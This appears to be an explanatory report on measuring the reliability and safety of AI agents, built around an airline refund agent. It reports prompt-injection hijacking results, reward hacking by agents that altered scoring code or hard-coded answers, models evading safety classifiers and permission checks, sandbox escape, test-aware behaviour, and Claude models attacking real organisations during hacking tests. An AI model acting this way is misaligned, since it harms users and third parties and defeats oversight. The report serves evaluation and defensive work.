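*Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that about 40% of one web server's failures came from a single setting and another 30% from a combination of two. Testing every pair of settings would therefore have caught around 70% of the failures, and testing every combination of three would have caught almost 90%. In *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe newer algorithms that make these larger sets of tests practical. According to NIST, testing combinations of up to six conditions is enough to find all the errors in most software.

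Nobody has shown that the failures of AI agents follow the same pattern. Ordinary software usually fails every time it runs with a bad combination of settings, so one test of each combination is enough. But if the refund agent fails at a certain pair of settings one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing the failure, while ten runs have an 89% chance. The airline should therefore repeat the array. Ten repeats of the 13 tests take 130 runs, while ten repeats of every combination would take 65,610.

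More fundamentally, a covering array can include only the conditions someone has listed. Rabanser and colleagues explain that classical engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Measuring it requires defining failure, listing the operating conditions and estimating how often each kind of demand occurs. An agent that reads free text and browses the web can encounter instructions, pages and tools that its designers never listed, and these keep changing.

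Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled, which the airline's policy did not allow. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. A tester could have covered every pair of fares, dates and payment methods without asking about bereavement travel. Rabanser and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by kinds of behaviour, abilities or known types of failure instead of by inputs, but they do not settle how to define it.

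### Fifteen models in the Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues combined most of these methods in one study, whose corrected version appeared in June 2026. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The researchers used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed a check for errors.

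Each agent ran every task five times under ordinary conditions. It then faced the five rewordings, the injected faults and a medium level of format changes. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether it had broken any rules. The results feed twelve measures in the four areas introduced earlier.

| Area | Main formula | Meaning of the terms |
|---|---|---|
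| Consistency of outcome | average of (2*p* − 1)² | *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded |
| Robustness | min(*A*′/*A*, 1) | *A* is the ordinary success rate, *A*′ the rate after the change |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² | *c* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | 1 − *v* × *w* | *v* is the share of tasks with a violation, *w* their average severity from 0.25 to 1 |

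A task that passes in all five runs, or fails in all five, gets a consistency score of 1. A task that passes four of five gets 0.36, and one that passes three gets 0.04. An earlier version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four passes scored the same as three.

Five runs are still too few to measure consistency precisely. An agent whose results were coin flips should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2 because flips sometimes agree by luck.

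The full consistency score also includes how much the agent's actions and costs varied from run to run. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. But their safety score can also hide them, since an agent that did something catastrophic in one task out of 100, and nothing else wrong, would score 0.99.

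### What the study found

Reliability improved slightly overall across 24 months of new models, but the gain was uneven. Agents became better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. They improved much less at giving the same result twice. On the airline tasks, most models were still overconfident, and their confidence ratings did no better than chance at separating successes from failures. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. An airline therefore could not use most of these agents' confidence ratings to decide which refunds a clerk should check.

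Agents handled tool faults and format changes well but varied widely in how well they handled reworded tasks. Rewording lowered performance only slightly for most leading models on the airline tasks, but substantially for several on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this is because the airline's tools allow only a few sensible courses of action, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

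The scores are online in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Robustness to faults ranges from 0.81 to 1.00 across the 15 agents, and robustness to rewording from 0.76 to 0.96. The test software hid nine in ten faults from the agents, so the fault scores are weak evidence that they can cope with failing tools. The rewording scores may partly reflect rewordings that changed the task. With only 26 airline tasks and five rewordings of each, the scores are also sensitive to single tasks. If an agent usually succeeds 80% of the time, failing all five rewordings of one task lowers its score to about 0.95.

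Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. But the formula for outcome consistency also gives high scores to agents that always fail. The agent with the lowest success rate on the tracker, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while two agents that succeed on 62% and 71% of tasks score 0.69 and 0.71.

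Part of the small gain in overall reliability comes from how the score works. Robustness makes up a third of the score and already lies between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent on the tracker, so it has little room to rise. Predictability rises almost automatically with success, since an agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. The three agents that succeed on fewer than 30% of tasks score between 0.43 and 0.59 on predictability, and the four that succeed on more than 74% score between 0.80 and 0.84.

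Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, that GPT-4o may misjudge safety, and that other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. They set the temperature to 0 where they could, and think this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that work best. The effect may be small, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0 did not make their coding agents' scores more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues also discovered that agents on GAIA could find the answers in a file in their working folder and on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked these routes for the final version.

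The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton University notes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. In late November 2026 the tracker still showed the same 15 agents. It did not include Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi-K3, the last two of which Li and colleagues tested, so it can't show whether the trend has continued.

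### A smaller test with harsher faults

Gupta's benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping, and varies the wording and the tool faults together. When a tool times out or rejects a call, the agent gets the error message and has to decide what to do.

Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with two scaffolds, ReAct and Reflexion. In ReAct, the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result in a loop. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. Gupta ran each task twice under each combination of conditions and added some tests of single fault types, for a total of 1,280 runs.

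With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the strongest changes, which included rewordings, irrelevant details and customers who corrected themselves halfway. Faults in up to a fifth of calls lowered the rate by 7.5 points with ReAct and by 10 with Reflexion. Faults therefore reduced success about as much as rewording did, whereas in the Princeton study they reduced it less than rewording. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the hidden retries in the Princeton study probably explain part of the difference.

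Gupta's finer comparisons rely on very small numbers. The drop from 96.9% to 88.1% is from 155 to 141 successes in 160 runs, on only 20 tasks. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better with stress, but under the strongest changes ReAct had 72 successes in 80 runs and Reflexion had 69. ReAct also recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52, a difference that could easily be chance. Refusals because of too many requests appeared to be the most harmful fault, but only by two runs in 80. Some other figures don't fit the design. For example, Gupta reports an 87.5% success rate on the five travel tasks, which is impossible with the 10 or 30 runs that the design allows.

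The benchmark is more useful as a model for an airline's own test than as a source of results. Because it varies wording and faults in the same runs, it can reveal an agent that can handle either variation alone but not both together.

### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

Some people object that we don't need to measure reliability separately, because agents will become reliable as they become more capable. An agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent and can correctly state 100% confidence every time.

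Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect. They argue that until agents are perfect, those with equal success rates can differ as much as the two 80% refund agents compared earlier. They also expect this to last, since researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

An agent's average success rate must be close to perfect before it nearly determines the agent's outcome consistency. If the average is *a*, consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². At 80% success the minimum is 0.36, so agents with the same average can differ widely in consistency. At 95% it is 0.81, and at 99% it is 0.96, which leaves almost no room for variation. The results of Li and colleagues also give the objection some support, because the model with the highest average in their tests also had the most tasks it solved on every attempt.

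The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing for an airline. Its refund policy doesn't get harder each year, so agents could come to handle nearly every refund correctly while still failing much of the latest benchmark.

The objection that a high success rate makes other measures redundant is weakest for robustness and safety. An airline's agent can complete every task in a benchmark and still fail when a customer rewords her request, because the benchmark contained only one wording. A high success rate also doesn't show whether the agent's rare failures are harmless or disastrous. Measuring robustness separately would be redundant only if the agent succeeded under all the conditions it will meet in service, and the airline can check that only for the conditions it has thought to test.

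## Testing against attackers and for rare harmful actions

Unlike customers who mistype or lose their temper, a fraudster is trying to make the refund agent fail. If the agent mishandles one honest request in 100, the airline can budget for the loss. But a fraudster will look for a request that gets an improper refund and then use it on every ticket, so the agent's success rate with honest customers is a poor guide to how much a fraudster could take.

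Many attacks on agents are prompt injections, in which an attacker puts instructions in text the agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. An agent asked to summarize the inbox reads these instructions and may follow them. At the airline, the instructions could be in a doctor's letter attached to a refund request. Testers call an injection indirect if it arrives in outside material like this, and direct if the attacker types it into the conversation.

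A customer can get money from an airline's agent without prompt injection, by falsely saying she is ill. The agent can follow its policy exactly and still pay her, so the airline has to ask for proof of illness, because testing the agent won't prevent this.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. Some testers instead report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, which can be far higher.

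### Why one success is enough

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, whatever happened in the others. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

This is pass@k with the attacker making the k attempts. With a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63% chance within 100. To keep the chance within 100 attempts down to 1%, the airline would have to hold the attacker's success rate per attempt to about one in 10,000.

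Because some targets are weaker than others, the formula overestimates what repeated attempts achieve, as it does for retries on ordinary tasks. Suppose an attack always works in one scenario out of 100 and never in the other 99. An attacker limited to one randomly chosen scenario has only a 1% chance of success, even after 100 attempts. But an attacker who can choose the scenario will pick the weak one and succeed every time.

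Attackers also learn from the agent's responses and adjust each new attempt, so the hundredth may be much more likely to succeed than the first.

### The first large measurements

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the effect of repeated attack attempts in January 2025. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). In each test, the agent came across data containing an attack while doing an ordinary task for a user. The attacks had five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to steal and delete the user's five largest files and then demand a ransom.

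The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt, and 80% with 25 attempts at each. Both the success rate and the potential damage varied widely across the five goals. Attacks that made the agent download and run a malicious program often worked. File theft rarely worked, but it would have done much more harm than a stray email. CAISI therefore advises testers to look at each goal separately as well as the average.

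The strongest of the older attacks succeeded against the same model 11% of the time. CAISI and Britain's AISI then developed new attacks against the model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on other tasks in that workplace. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, which the testers had not designed them for.

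In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a much larger exercise, a public competition. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. Each setting had its own tools, rules and definition of a violation. The participants did not know which model they were attacking. AI judges scored the attempts, and government experts ruled on appeals that needed closer review.

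Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Yet every model committed every type of violation that the competition targeted. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. An airline whose agent reads attachments should therefore test for attacks in the attachments at least as thoroughly as for attacks in the conversation.

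The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models. A single attack was enough for 20% to 60% of the violations, depending on the model, and ten were enough for nearly all of them on most models. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with attacks already known to work. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the competition, so an attacker could practise on one model and then use the attacks that worked against an airline that runs another. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

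A later competition had a similar outcome. According to CAISI, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models and succeeded at least once against each model.

### Success by number of attempts

Some developers now publish system cards, the reports that accompany new models, with attack success rates after different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for one, ten and 100 attempts on that model. VentureBeat reported results for up to 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 system card. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for up to 15 attempts from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

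The table compares these results, and CAISI's, with what the formula predicts from the first attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 80% after 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | over 99.9% |
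| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% after 15 | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.07% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.0% |

The formula's estimates are fairly accurate when the success rate is low and there are few attempts, but far too high when either number is large. This is because the weakest targets are broken early, so later attempts are made against harder ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 79% success rate by the eighth attempt, but the real attacker took up to 200 attempts to reach that rate.

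That model's results also depended heavily on the kind of work. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. The attack success rate for screen-based work was still 57.1% after 200 attempts with the safeguards on.

On the newer benchmark, the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic notes that Fable 5.1's few failures were mostly in screen-based work. In tool use, the category closest to the refund agent's job, its rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. That result is encouraging for the airline, but the benchmark uses fixed attacks that people developed against other models.

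### Attackers that adapt

Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then runs it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026, Gray Swan built a stronger version by training it longer on more varied attacks.

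The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. All three models reasoned before answering. The safeguards in the last column inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | Older Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% (31) | 56.9% (38) | 12.8% (36) |
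| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% (27) | 90.9% (40) | 18.2% (40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 19.5% (36) | 15.8% (35) |

Claude Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to 9% when only the attacker changed. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and a low rate may just mean that the attacker was weak.

Scenarios also differ in how easy they are to attack. The older Shade succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 0.3% of attempts. If success had been equally likely in every scenario, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only seven did.

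The safeguards cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 by four fifths, but 200 attempts were still enough for attacks to succeed in all 40 scenarios. Such safeguards are much more valuable if something else limits how often an attacker can try.

A model that resists attacks well in one kind of work may not do so in another. When the models operated a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attempts (0.07%) succeeded against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.25% against Sonnet 5. In coding, Sonnet 5 was more robust than Fable 5.1.

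Fable 5.1's coding results mostly describe an older model. During the stronger Shade's attacks, a classifier, a program that screens requests for signs of dangerous cyber work, passed about 64% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. The classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks, so these results don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest. An airline should therefore test the service as its customers will use it, including any model that takes over requests.

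Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately favourable to the attacker. Shade practises on the same scenarios it will attack, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up and is more likely to be detected after repeated attempts. These are good reasons to treat the 91% as a stress-test result, not a forecast. But Anthropic also points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, so each agent sees only one attempt and no one sees a suspicious series of failures.

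An airline could block an account after three failed attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, this limits an attacker to a 3% chance per account, but an attacker who opens 34 accounts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Having the cancellation tool itself check the fare, the booking date and the insurance would be more effective. Then even an attacker with complete control of the model couldn't get a refund on an uninsured economy ticket. Testers could check the tool with ordinary code and keep the attack tests for decisions that code can't make, such as whether a doctor's letter is convincing.

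### Searching for harm without an attacker

No attacker was involved when the gym agent removed a stranger from a waiting list. Actions like this may be too rare to appear in a random sample of tasks, so testers create situations that are likely to provoke them. Creating these situations by hand is slow, so several developers and researchers now use AI models for most of the work.

Anthropic released one such tool, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what to investigate. For the refund agent, the instruction might be to test whether the agent will hide a mistaken charge from a customer if a manager tells it to. According to Anthropic, a model called the auditor then simulates the scenario. The auditor might play both the manager and the customer and make up what the booking database returns. It can continue the conversation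 for many turns and try a different approach if the agent behaves well.

Another model, the judge, scores the full conversation on several kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and cooperation with harmful requests. Petri runs many of these conversations in parallel, and people then review the most worrying ones, according to Anthropic. Petri can therefore explore far more situations than Yao and colleagues could with their handwritten customer scripts. But its results depend on the judge, because an improvised conversation has no correct final database to compare with, as each of those scripts did.

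In a first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. The models' misbehaviour included deceiving users, undermining human oversight and helping people with harmful requests. Some also reported apparent wrongdoing by the organisation they were working for. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* quotes Anthropic's view that current models generally shouldn't report wrongdoing, because they could breach people's privacy or leak information through a misunderstanding. Testers may therefore have to set a policy on whether an action counts as harmful before the judge can score it.

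Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

### What the audits found and missed

Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In September 2026, it reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored slightly worse overall than Opus 5 in its automated audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Opus 5 and more often accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit limits or to say it had finished a task when it had not.

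An airline could learn more from these separate findings than from the overall rating. A refund agent that acts on claims it can't verify might pay anyone who says a supervisor approved the refund, even if it follows written limits well.

The audit also missed that the model had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. A partner discovered this while testing the model. Outside evaluators, rather than internal tests, had also caught earlier incidents in which Claude models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in situations the audit rarely tests.

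### Checking the judge

Testers check a judge by having people score some of the same conversations. When harm is rare, the overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose ten of 10,000 conversations are harmful, and the judge catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would agree with a careful human reader on 99% of the conversations. A judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99.9% but miss all ten harmful conversations.

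Two other figures are more informative: this judge catches 90% of the harmful conversations, but only nine of the 109 it flags, or 8%, are harmful. People can find the false alarms by reading all 109, but they won't find the one harmful conversation the judge missed. A random sample of 300 of the unflagged conversations would have only a 3% chance of including it. Testers can instead add conversations that people have already marked as harmful and count how many the judge catches.

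Judges can also be biased. Mythos 5.1 graded conversations slightly more leniently when Anthropic told it that Claude had written them. An airline whose agent runs on Claude could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as the judge and comparing both models' judgments with those of its own staff.

The auditor can cause errors too. Open Source For You warns that the auditor can reveal that the situation is a test. If it does, the judge may accurately score behaviour that real customers would never see.

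### How often the worst case happens

Audits and attack tests are designed to find failures, so an airline should not expect the same failure rates in ordinary service. Suppose the refund agent misleads the customer in 20% of audit conversations about mistaken charges. If one real conversation in 1,000 is about a mistaken charge, and the agent behaves the same way there, it will mislead about one customer in 5,000, or two a month if it handles 10,000 conversations a month. The testers could halve the audit's failure rate by adding an equal number of easy scenarios, without making the agent any safer.

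To turn an audit result into an expected number of failures, the airline needs to know how common each situation is. It can estimate this from past conversations, or measure the failure rate more directly by replaying them, as OpenAI does before releasing models.

This works much less well for attacks, because attackers choose how often to attack. A prompt injection that has never appeared in the airline's records could arrive in thousands of messages the day after someone discovers it. The airline therefore has to consider how many attempts an attacker could make and how much harm each success would do. It may reasonably accept two misleading answers a month but refuse to deploy an agent if a single message can make it empty an account.

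Developers can monitor real use to estimate how often a model acts harmfully without an attacker. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it starting other agents with those checks turned off. These happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model responses). The model was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a goal of its own.

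Even a rate of 0.01% can matter for a busy agent. At six steps each, 10,000 refunds a month take about 60,000 completions, so that rate would mean six incidents a month. The airline's actual rate could be very different, since booking tools create different opportunities for harmful actions than Anthropic's internal systems do.

Monitoring can measure only the failures it detects, but audits can show what to look for. If an audit finds that the agent misleads customers about mistaken charges, the airline can have its staff read every real conversation on that subject in its records.

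## When test results do not carry over to real use

Repeating a test reduces random error but does not correct mistakes in the test itself. Suppose the refund agent handles 90% of requests correctly, but a fifth of the answer keys contradict the airline's policy, so correct runs fail those tasks. The agent's measured success rate will be about 72%. Increasing the number of independent runs from 100 to 10,000 would reduce the margin of error from about nine points to about one, but the measured rate would still be about 18 points too low.

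### Wrong answer keys

The original airline tasks in τ-bench had this problem. In one of the 24 flawed tasks that *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes, a customer's flight is late but he doesn't want to change or cancel his booking. The policy allows compensation for a delay only after a change or cancellation, yet the answer key requires the agent to send him a $150 certificate, so an agent has to break the policy to pass.

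Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys and added detail to vague customer scripts. They then ran three models three times on both versions.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first with a gain of 34 points, which is too large to be chance. The small differences on the original tasks could easily be chance. Part of the gain probably comes from the clearer scripts, which made the tasks easier as well as fairer.

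In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separately reviewed the same 50 tasks and found 25 of them flawed. Leaving these out raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. The average on the flawed tasks must therefore have been about 1.6%, meaning the agents almost never passed one of them five times in a row.

The doubling doesn't mean that flawed tasks caused most of the agents' inconsistency. In *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), removing the flawed tasks raised the average success rate of a tool-calling agent built on GPT-4o from 42% to 60%, and its pass^5 from 20% to 32%. Pass^5 was 47% of the average before the correction and 54% after it, so most of the inconsistency came from the agent itself.

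Other benchmarks contain similar mistakes. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes coding tasks whose tests require an exact error message that is not in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem but words the message differently fails.

People can check every task for flaws, but even careful reviewers disagree. Twenty airline tasks appeared on both reviews' lists of flawed tasks, and nine others appeared on only one. Models can help narrow the search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues considered flawed, but it also flagged nine that they considered sound.

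Their search was also biased. They began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and asked the models to examine only failed runs. This is a good way to find errors that make agents look worse than they are, but it will not find tasks that bad runs can pass.

### Graders that accept bad work

τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, has tasks of that kind. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. On these, the grader can't tell a correct run from doing nothing. An agent that should refuse a refund leaves the database as it was, but so does an agent that crashes when the customer says hello.

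A program can work and still be unacceptable. *SWE-Gate* (2026) adds tests for the constraints that a code reviewer would impose. Four models produced 644 patches (proposed code changes) that passed the ordinary tests, but 221 of them (34%) failed the added ones.

Some agents get a passing grade without solving the task. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases from several testing organisations in which agents copied answers found online, returned fixed values instead of writing a working program, or altered the code that scored them. Such runs count as successes, so an agent that repeats them can achieve a very high pass^k.

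Replacing the tests with a model that grades the work may make this problem worse. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had three models grade patches by 35 coding agents and compared their grades with test results. For the median agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that had failed the tests, and the other two graders accepted about 66%. On comparable tasks, all three accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half.

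This could mislead an airline that upgrades its agent but keeps the same grader. If the old agent fails 20% of requests and the grader accepts 40% of those failures, the measured success rate is 88%. If the new agent also fails 20% but the grader accepts 65% of its failures, the measured rate is 93%. The airline would see a five-point improvement even though the agent still fails customers just as often.

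### Fitting an agent to its tests

An airline that finds failures will usually edit the agent's instructions and run the same tasks again. Some of the improvement will be luck. If it tries 20 versions of the instructions on 50 tasks, and every version has an 80% chance of passing each task, the best of the 20 will score about 90% on average.

AI agents that develop software can fit it to the tests much more directly. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) gave coding agents 25 assignments to create, extend or improve other agents. For the ten assignments to create an agent from scratch, the coding agent received a written requirement and two example cases to test its work on. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six cases that the coding agent had never seen, which included parts of the requirement that the examples left out.

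Five models each attempted the ten assignments, producing 50 agents. Eleven of these scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. One of the eleven had its two examples written directly into the code.

Fitting to the examples explains only part of that drop. Two cases can't test every part of a long requirement, so an agent could do well on both and still lack functions it needed later. Many of the new agents also didn't work properly. Wang and colleagues traced runs on unseen cases across all the new agents, and in 58% of those runs the agent crashed, ran out of time or otherwise produced no valid result.

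The five assignments to improve a working agent are a cleaner comparison, because the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. Scores on these assignments rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 points on the unseen ones. For one assignment, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords in each request and followed a prepared procedure for the matching category. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases but fell 15.1 points on the unseen ones. Similarly, a refund agent with an added rule to approve any request that mentions illness would do well on the sick customer's case but would also approve refunds for people without insurance.

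The standard remedy is a hidden test set, which developers don't see while they work. It becomes less reliable each time the airline looks at the hidden score and changes the agent in response, because each change fits the agent a little more to the hidden tasks. A hidden set also omits whatever its writer didn't think of, so if the same person wrote the visible tasks and forgot bereavement travel, the hidden ones probably leave it out too.

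Tests that exaggerate success could still be good enough for choosing between two versions of an agent. *OWE-Bench* (2026) predicts that this will be easier than forecasting whether a version will hold up in use, since image classifiers became less accurate on new test sets but largely kept their ranking. In AgentSWE, however, only 13 of the 25 attempts to improve a working agent produced a version that beat the original on unseen cases, and nine produced a worse one.

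### Models that recognise a test

Even a sound task with a correct grader can give misleading results if the agent notices that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call noticing the test evaluation awareness. To measure it, they can ask the model whether a conversation is a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't reveal whether the model had recognised the test while it was working. They can also search the model's written reasoning or its internal activations for signs of recognition.

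Most signs of evaluation awareness do not appear in a model's written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of a system card that Anthropic published in April 2026, reports that in the company's behavioural audit, internal signals alone indicated awareness in 6.5% of individual turns, the written text alone in 0.8%, and both in 0.3%. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with any indication of awareness.

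The latest rates are higher, though the measure is different. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These transcripts come from staged and often strange scenarios, so a model may recognise an ordinary refund test less often.

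Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Some testers no longer trust their own results. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which included chances to commit blackmail, because the model had often remarked that it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for the same reason.

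A model that recognises a test may or may not behave differently, and cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's system card gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six behaved worse in the tests, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is watching.

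Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. A refund agent that thinks a test is measuring how quickly it satisfies customers might approve a refund that it would question in real use.

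Other results conflict on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. But in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

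An airline therefore has no standard correction to apply to its test scores, but it could run its own tasks with and without such a line and compare the results. A large difference would be a warning, while a small one would be weaker evidence because the agent may have recognised the test both times.

### Agents that left their test environments

Models have also made the opposite mistake, treating the real world as a test, and caused real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, covers four incidents from its tests of hacking ability. In each, the agent had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack.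 In seven runs, four Claude models attacked real organisations.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included that company because it had the same name as the fictional one. An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but this was partly luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the trajectory. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

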